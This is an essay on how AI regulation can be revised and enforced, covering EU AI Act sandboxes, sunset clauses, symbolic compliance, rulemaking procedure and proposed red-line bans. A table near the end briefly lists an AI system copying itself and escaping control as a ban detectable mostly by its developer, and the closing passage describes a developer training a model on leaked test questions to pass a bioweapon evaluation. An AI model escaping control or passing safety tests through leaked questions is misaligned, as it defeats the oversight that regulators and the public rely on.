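The Act should produce much more evidence once it applies in full. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how that evidence is supposed to reach the Commission. Companies learn what the rules mean in practice when they test their products. National authorities, outside assessors, standards bodies and the AI Office then collect some of these lessons and pass them to the Commission, which can adjust the details or propose a new law.

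Much of the evidence may never leave the company. Suppose a small firm builds software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the software to be accurate and robust but sets no numerical threshold, so the firm's engineers and lawyers choose a test and a pass mark. In many cases the firm does its own assessment, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues expect what it learns to stay mostly inside the firm. If an outside body does the assessment, it can share what it learns. In a sandbox, the firm and the authority write a joint exit report that other regulators can use.

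This is a prediction from the text of the law, because few companies have been through the process. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by an overlapping group that includes an author from the AI Office, identifies a further problem. It concludes that no common framework connects the Act's other sources of evidence, which include incident reports, inspections, monitoring of products after sale and tests in real-world conditions. An inspector in Spain and a sandbox in Finland might discover the same weakness in hiring software and describe it so differently that nobody notices it is the same one.

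Other evidence, such as a company report on the RubyGems incident, never enters the system. LawAI notes that OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. The AI Office can't improve the rules based on incidents it doesn't hear about.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn against settling the technical details too early, because some uncertainty lets companies and regulators work out what a vague requirement should mean. This is a reasonable argument against rigid standards in a young field. But New York's hiring law was also vague, and employers used that to decide it didn't apply to them. Regulators learn from uncertainty only if they find out how companies resolved it. The EU could require each company that assesses itself to file a one-page form stating the test it chose, the pass mark and its reasons. That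 would cost little, and after a year the Commission would have thousands of examples to compare.

### What have sandboxes taught regulators?

Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox by August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. The idea comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016, and firms in it could test new products, with safeguards, on a limited number of real customers.

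The authority reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms in the first group that finished testing were moving towards a wider launch. The best independent study, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues' *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), used the fact that groups of firms entered the sandbox at different times. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

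These results show that the sandbox helped the firms in it, perhaps because investors took admission as a good sign. They don't show whether customers were better off or whether the authority wrote better rules. Buscemi and colleagues summarise Allen's 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that the benefits to firms improved the wider regulatory system. They also cite research suggesting that a simpler "innovation hub", where firms can ask a regulator for advice, provides many of the same benefits.

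An AI sandbox would be more useful if the regulator decided beforehand what it wanted to learn. Buscemi and colleagues recommend this, along with keeping negative results, reporting in a comparable form and creating a way for findings to change the rules. A sandbox for the bioweapon rule could have several developers run a short and a long version of the trial on the same models. If both versions produced the same results, the agency could adopt the short one and save everyone months. The agency should have to publish its decision by a fixed date, even if nothing changes.

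### Does frequent revision deter investment?

A company that can't predict the rules may put off an investment until it can. This matters for AI because developers commit money early. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so rules that are revised every year could change twice before it opens.

Unstable policy has deterred investment in other industries. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Kira Fabrizio (2013) found that when American states required electricity companies to use renewable power, the requirements led to less new investment in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a reform of their electricity markets than in other states. Investors had apparently learned that such states might reverse their policies again. Congress let a federal tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003,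 and new wind capacity fell by more than 70% in each of the following years.

But in both examples investors feared a sudden reversal or the loss of the whole policy, which are both unlike a yearly adjustment under a published formula. Laws without planned revision aren't always stable either. The EU postponed its high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to start, which penalised companies that had prepared on time.

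Revisions would be easier to plan for if an agency changed a threshold only once a year, announced the new figure six months ahead, explained the formula and limited the size of each change. In the earlier example, a law that started in July with a threshold of 10^25 would need a tenfold cut every July to keep up with Ho's best guess, and the agency could announce each cut in January. The agency could also let models already on the market keep their old status unless new evidence showed they were dangerous.

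Fixed dates won't help if progress suddenly speeds up. If progress reached fiftyfold a year, dangerous models would drop below the example threshold after seven months. The law therefore needs a narrow, predictable exception. For example, if any model below the threshold fails the bioweapon trial, the agency could bring similar models under the rule within weeks. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends such "if-then" triggers for public bodies that use AI, along with a review every three or six months. Quarterly reviews seem sensible for an agency's internal monitoring but too frequent for changes to the law.

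### Do expiring laws invite lobbying?

Every renewal date gives companies another chance to weaken a law. Companies have permanent staff to follow the subject, while the public may have forgotten why the law exists. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Businesses had to keep lobbying for it, and politicians had a regular reason to ask them for support.

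An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a policy will end, either. The American ban on safety rules for passengers in commercial spacecraft was due to expire in 2012, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 2028. A temporary pause in AI regulation could also last much longer than its supporters proposed.

Permanent laws attract lobbying too, as the EU's Digital Omnibus shows, but a legislature can reduce the opportunities for it. It can make the prohibition on helping to build biological weapons permanent and open only the trial and the pass mark to review. It can also limit politicians to accepting or rejecting a revision as a whole. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it. The United States used a similar method to close military bases, which members of Congress had usually fought to protect in their own districts. An independent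 commission drew up a list of closures, which went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress rejected none of the five lists between 1988 and 2005.

If a legislature wants an expiry date, it should attach the date to exemptions from a safety rule. An AI law might exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but only for two years at a time. To renew the exemption, the agency would have to publish evidence that such models still can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Companies that wanted the exemption would have a reason to help produce that evidence. If the agency did nothing, the safety rule would cover more models instead of disappearing.

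## When does procedure get in the way of safety?

Review dates, comment periods and appeals all take officials' time, and companies can use each to their advantage. Some critics therefore doubt that better procedure would make AI much safer. Others think a few dangers warrant a ban even before there are institutions to administer it.

### Compliance on paper

A developer could meet every procedural duty in California's SB 53 and still release a model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon. It would only have to write a weak safety framework, follow it and publish the required reports.

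The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this kind of compliance became normal under American laws against job discrimination. These laws are broad and vague, so in practice personnel managers and lawyers decide what counts as obeying them. They write anti-harassment policies, set up grievance procedures and run training. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that many of these measures are symbolic compliance, meaning that they show an employer takes the law seriously but do little to reduce discrimination.

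*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated a grievance procedure or a written policy as a sign that the employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether it worked, so employers in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them.

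The same could happen with AI. Suppose the victims of an attack sue a developer for carelessness, and the developer points to its safety framework, its risk committee and a clean audit. If every competitor has them too, a judge may conclude that they amount to reasonable care, even if nobody has shown that they reduce the risk. Frontier AI has all three conditions that Edelman links to symbolic compliance: vague laws, a lack of clear measures of results, and intermediaries, such as compliance lawyers, who interpret the law for companies.

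Some evidence already comes from AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Employees said they had time only for superficial checks, and some feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. In one study from 2023, many people ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

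But the review also found progress. In the early studies, fairness testing mostly depended on a few motivated employees, while later studies describe specialist staff and regular procedures. Regulation helped even before it took effect, because employees could cite it to persuade managers to pay for the work.

Most of these studies report what employees told researchers, and only two used controlled experiments, so they can't show how much harm the superficial checks let through. They also include little about generative AI. Deng and colleagues list frontier laboratories among the places researchers still need to study.

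The evidence on discrimination also suggests that some internal procedures work much better than others. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Training did little to raise the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular staff or committees responsible for the results did considerably more. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that managers' reshaping of the law isn't always harmful. In Massachusetts, factories cut pollution after a law required them to write plans, although they didn't have to follow those plans.

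Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. For the bioweapon rule, an agency could ask each developer to list every launch in the past year that a test had delayed or changed. If a developer ran twenty tests and changed nothing, its models might be safe or its tests might be weak, and an inspector should find out which. The statute could also say that having a safety framework isn't by itself evidence of reasonable care.

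### Who gains from delay?

A more radical criticism is that procedure makes government worse at protecting people. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) argues that American lawyers assume procedural safeguards make agencies more accountable and overlook the safeguards' drawbacks. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the article has since persuaded "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka.

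Each required step takes staff away from other work. Agencies tend to be short of people, and the same managers oversee many projects, so even a small task can hold up a rule until somebody has time for it. Opponents can use the delay to lobby, or wait for the next election.

Some steps also let another body stop a rule. When Bagley was writing, the White House office that reviews rules had about four dozen staff, who handled between 415 and 831 significant actions a year. Roughly one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. An agency that expects a lawsuit may therefore weaken its rule or drop it.

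These burdens fall mainly on agencies that act. An agency that decides not to enforce a rule rarely has to defend that choice in court. A company can sue over a rule that costs it money, but the people the rule protects often can't sue to make it stronger. Bagley cites a case in which a court dismissed a drivers' group's challenge to a federal road safety standard because it considered the extra risk to drivers too speculative. Under the bioweapon rule, a developer could probably sue over an extra month of testing, while someone worried about a slightly higher chance of a pandemic would struggle to get a court to hear the case.

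Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee have challenged the claim that procedure paralyses agencies. They counted federal rules over several decades and found that agencies issued many of them, fairly quickly. Bagley replies that the worry is about expensive, contested rules, not routine ones, and that an agency might issue several weak rules because it can't get one strong rule through. He adds that he would expect more rules anyway as the world became more complicated. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe how many rules agencies would have issued with less procedure. Significant workplace safety standards do take more than seven years on average, which fits Bagley's account.

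Procedure can protect safety rules too. During the first Trump administration, courts repeatedly stopped agencies from suspending rules without following the required steps. Bagley accepts this but thinks that, on balance, procedure makes it easier to dismantle regulation than to build it. He is probably right about frontier AI at the moment. The United States has few federal safety rules for procedure to protect, and developers keep releasing models while an agency deliberates.

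Bagley proposes cutting back old procedures and treating new ones with suspicion. He stresses that Congress and the president could still restrain agencies. The export controls on Claude Fable make this less reassuring, since Congress could only ask questions about them. A sensible compromise would remove steps from general rulemaking, where delay favours developers, but keep strong protections for a company facing an order directed specifically at it.

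### Can AI make government easier to check?

Courts and legislators rely on procedure, which Bagley treats mainly as a burden, because they can't repeat an agency's technical work. An agency has to become more expert to regulate a complicated technology, and that makes its decisions harder for outsiders to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this problem the "capability-accountability trap". Capability is a government's ability to process information and act at the scale a problem demands. Accountability means that the government answers to the public and stays within the law.

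Caputo traces the problem back to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Since then, duties to keep records, give reasons and disclose information have accumulated until the procedure itself is hard to understand. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recently took three years to tighten its limit on fine particles in the air, a change to one number. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it introduced the new rule with a 200-page explanation, although the law requires only a "concise general statement".

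In Caputo's view, the Supreme Court has responded by moving decisions to people the public can more easily identify. *Loper Bright* gave judges more say over what statutes mean, and *Jarkesy* sent some penalty cases to juries. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, so Congress can't count on fixed terms to protect the members of an AI commission from the president. Caputo agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to follow, but thinks its solution gives up expertise just when advanced AI requires more of it.

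Caputo would instead use AI to make expert decisions easier to check. An agency writing the bioweapon rule could use a model to sort thousands of comments, and a judge could use another to find serious objections that the agency never answered. Federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI. Caputo proposes three legal changes to govern such uses:

- For each AI system that contributes to a decision, the agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier". It would record the system's purpose, its versions, and how the agency tested and monitored it.
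- A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update to the system changes the rule it applies. The agency would then have to go through a new procedure, as it would if it rewrote the rule.
- Under "deference to audit", judges would give weight to an agency's use of AI if it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

Caputo expects this to reduce the total burden, because an agency could test a system once and rely on the result in many decisions. That seems plausible for routine work such as sorting comments, but less convincing when a decision depends on one unusual fact. A system might sort 99% of comments correctly and misfile the one from a virologist who had found a fatal flaw in the trial. "Deference to audit" also depends on auditors knowing how to test AI systems, and the methods for doing so are still far from settled.

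An AI regulator might also find that the best tools for handling public comments come from a company it regulates. If the agency used a developer's model to summarise comments on a rule about that developer, critics would have reason to doubt the summary. The agency could run the same comments through a competitor's model, or through a model with published weights on its own computers, and have staff read the comments that the two models summarised differently.

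Both sides can use AI. A trade association could use it to produce 10,000 detailed objections in an afternoon, and the agency would have to answer the significant ones.

### Who turns up?

Even without AI, companies send agencies far more material than anyone else does. The most detailed evidence comes from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which covers 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industrial plants. It counts contacts before the EPA published each proposal as well as the formal comments afterwards.

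| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules they commented on | 100% | 48% |

Before each proposal, the EPA and industry also exchanged an average of 86 written communications over formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule.

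The EPA made about 13 significant changes to each rule after receiving comments, and 83% of these changes weakened the rule. Rules that drew more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes. The agency also rejected more than half of requests to make a rule stricter, but only about a third of requests to relax it.

These figures are stronger evidence of unequal participation than of capture. The law students who classified the changes often disagreed about some categories, and they couldn't separate trivial changes from important ones. Some of the weakening was probably justified, because companies know things about their own equipment that the EPA doesn't.

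Public interest groups had concentrated instead on suing the EPA when it missed the legal deadlines for issuing rules. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders that resulted from such suits. Wagner and colleagues think environmental groups brought most or all of these suits, which are cheap and almost always succeed. Without them, many of the rules would have come later. But the suits may also have made the EPA depend more on industry for information, as agencies do when they are in a hurry.

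Environmental groups also won five of the six cases that reached a final judgment. But courts can correct only the rules that somebody challenges. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner's later study of the same 90 rules, found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them.

Abolishing public comments wouldn't solve the problem. In the informal contacts before a proposal, industry outnumbered public interest groups by 120 to 1 (84/0.7). In the comments, which the law opens to everyone, the ratio was about 15 to 1. An agency that dropped the comment period would still meet companies in private, as the chairs of the EU's code of practice did in workshops closed to other participants.

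Rules on frontier AI will probably draw comments from a wider range of people than rules on brick kilns. Public interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on each air-toxics rule that major newspapers covered, and 1.4 on each of the others. Newspapers will certainly cover a rule on AI and biological weapons, but they are much less likely to cover an annex on how many novices the trial needs, even though a developer could use a small trial to hide a dangerous result. On technical questions like this, the agency could pay independent statisticians and biologists to comment. Bagley mentions a similar proposal from Wagner to subsidise public interest groups, along with strict limits on how much material anyone can submit.

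Someone also has to keep reviewing a rule after it is final. The law requires the EPA to revisit its air-toxics rules periodically. According to E&E News' *Records show industry sway on toxic emissions rollback*, the agency's rules for coke plants were almost two decades old when it proposed an update in 2023.

### Should some bans come first?

If companies can wait out or dominate a slow process, a legislature might do better to ban the worst uses of AI immediately. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to do this together. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It asks governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. No such agreement existed in early December.

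Supporters of a shared limit on AI argue that some harms would be too large to risk learning from experience, and that AI may become harder to control if governments wait. No company wants to stop while its competitors continue, so a shared limit could let all of them stop. Countries that disagree about most AI policy might still agree on a few things AI should never do. Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons provide some precedents.

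How much machinery a ban needs depends largely on who could detect a breach:

| Ban | Who could detect a breach? | What the ban still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an app designed to make fake nude pictures of real people | Anyone who sees the advertisement or tries the app | A short definition and ordinary prosecutors |
| A chatbot claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks | Anyone who asks it | A fine and an office that takes complaints |
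| Letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons | The government that controls the weapons | An order inside each country, but inspection if rivals want proof |
| Releasing a model that materially helps someone build a biological weapon | Trained testers with access to the model | A definition, a trial, inspectors and sanctions |
| Building an AI system that can copy itself and escape control | Mostly the developer | A definition, access to unreleased models and sanctions |

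The first two bans could start within months because existing courts and consumer agencies could enforce them. Enforcers would still miss some offenders, such as an anonymous seller abroad. The nuclear ban needs little administration at home because a government can give orders to its own forces. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can easily verify what the other does.

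For the last two, a ban without inspection would rely on the honesty of whoever had most to gain by breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had this weakness. It banned a whole class of weapons but created no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who by 2023 had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. The Global Call seems to take account of this difference, since it asks for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

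A legislature can still pass the ban before the details are ready, and give companies a reason to want them finished. In 1984 the US Congress voted to end the burial of untreated hazardous waste and told the EPA to set treatment standards in stages. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, the remaining wastes would face an almost total ban on burial. Companies that produced those wastes therefore needed the EPA to finish, and it did so on time.

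An AI law could similarly forbid the release of new models above a compute threshold from January 2029 unless the agency had published its bioweapon trial by then. Delay would then cost developers money instead of giving them more time without a rule. But developers might press the agency to publish an easy trial, and a president who wanted to stop all new models could tell the agency to publish nothing. Congress could reduce the second risk by letting developers sue over a missed deadline, as environmental groups did over air toxics.

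### Which steps are worth the time?

Even with a ban or a rule, someone still has to decide which procedures to keep. A step is usually worth keeping if it could reveal a fact that would change the decision, or if it lets outsiders find out who influenced the decision and why.

A public log of meetings meets this test. The EPA had no legal duty to record its early contacts with companies, but it recorded many of them, so Wagner and colleagues could count them. An AI regulator should have to publish the date, participants and subject of every meeting with a developer about a draft rule. Each entry would take an official a few minutes. If the log showed 84 meetings with developers and none with biologists who had no stake in the result, the agency could still invite some of those biologists before it published the proposal.

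The wait of at least 30 days before a new American rule takes effect can reduce safety. It normally gives companies time to prepare, but suppose someone leaks the test questions in the bioweapon rule and the agency replaces them. Developers don't have to change anything to comply, so they don't need that time. The wait would add no new facts and make nobody more accountable, but a developer could use the month to train its model on the leaked questions and pass the old test.
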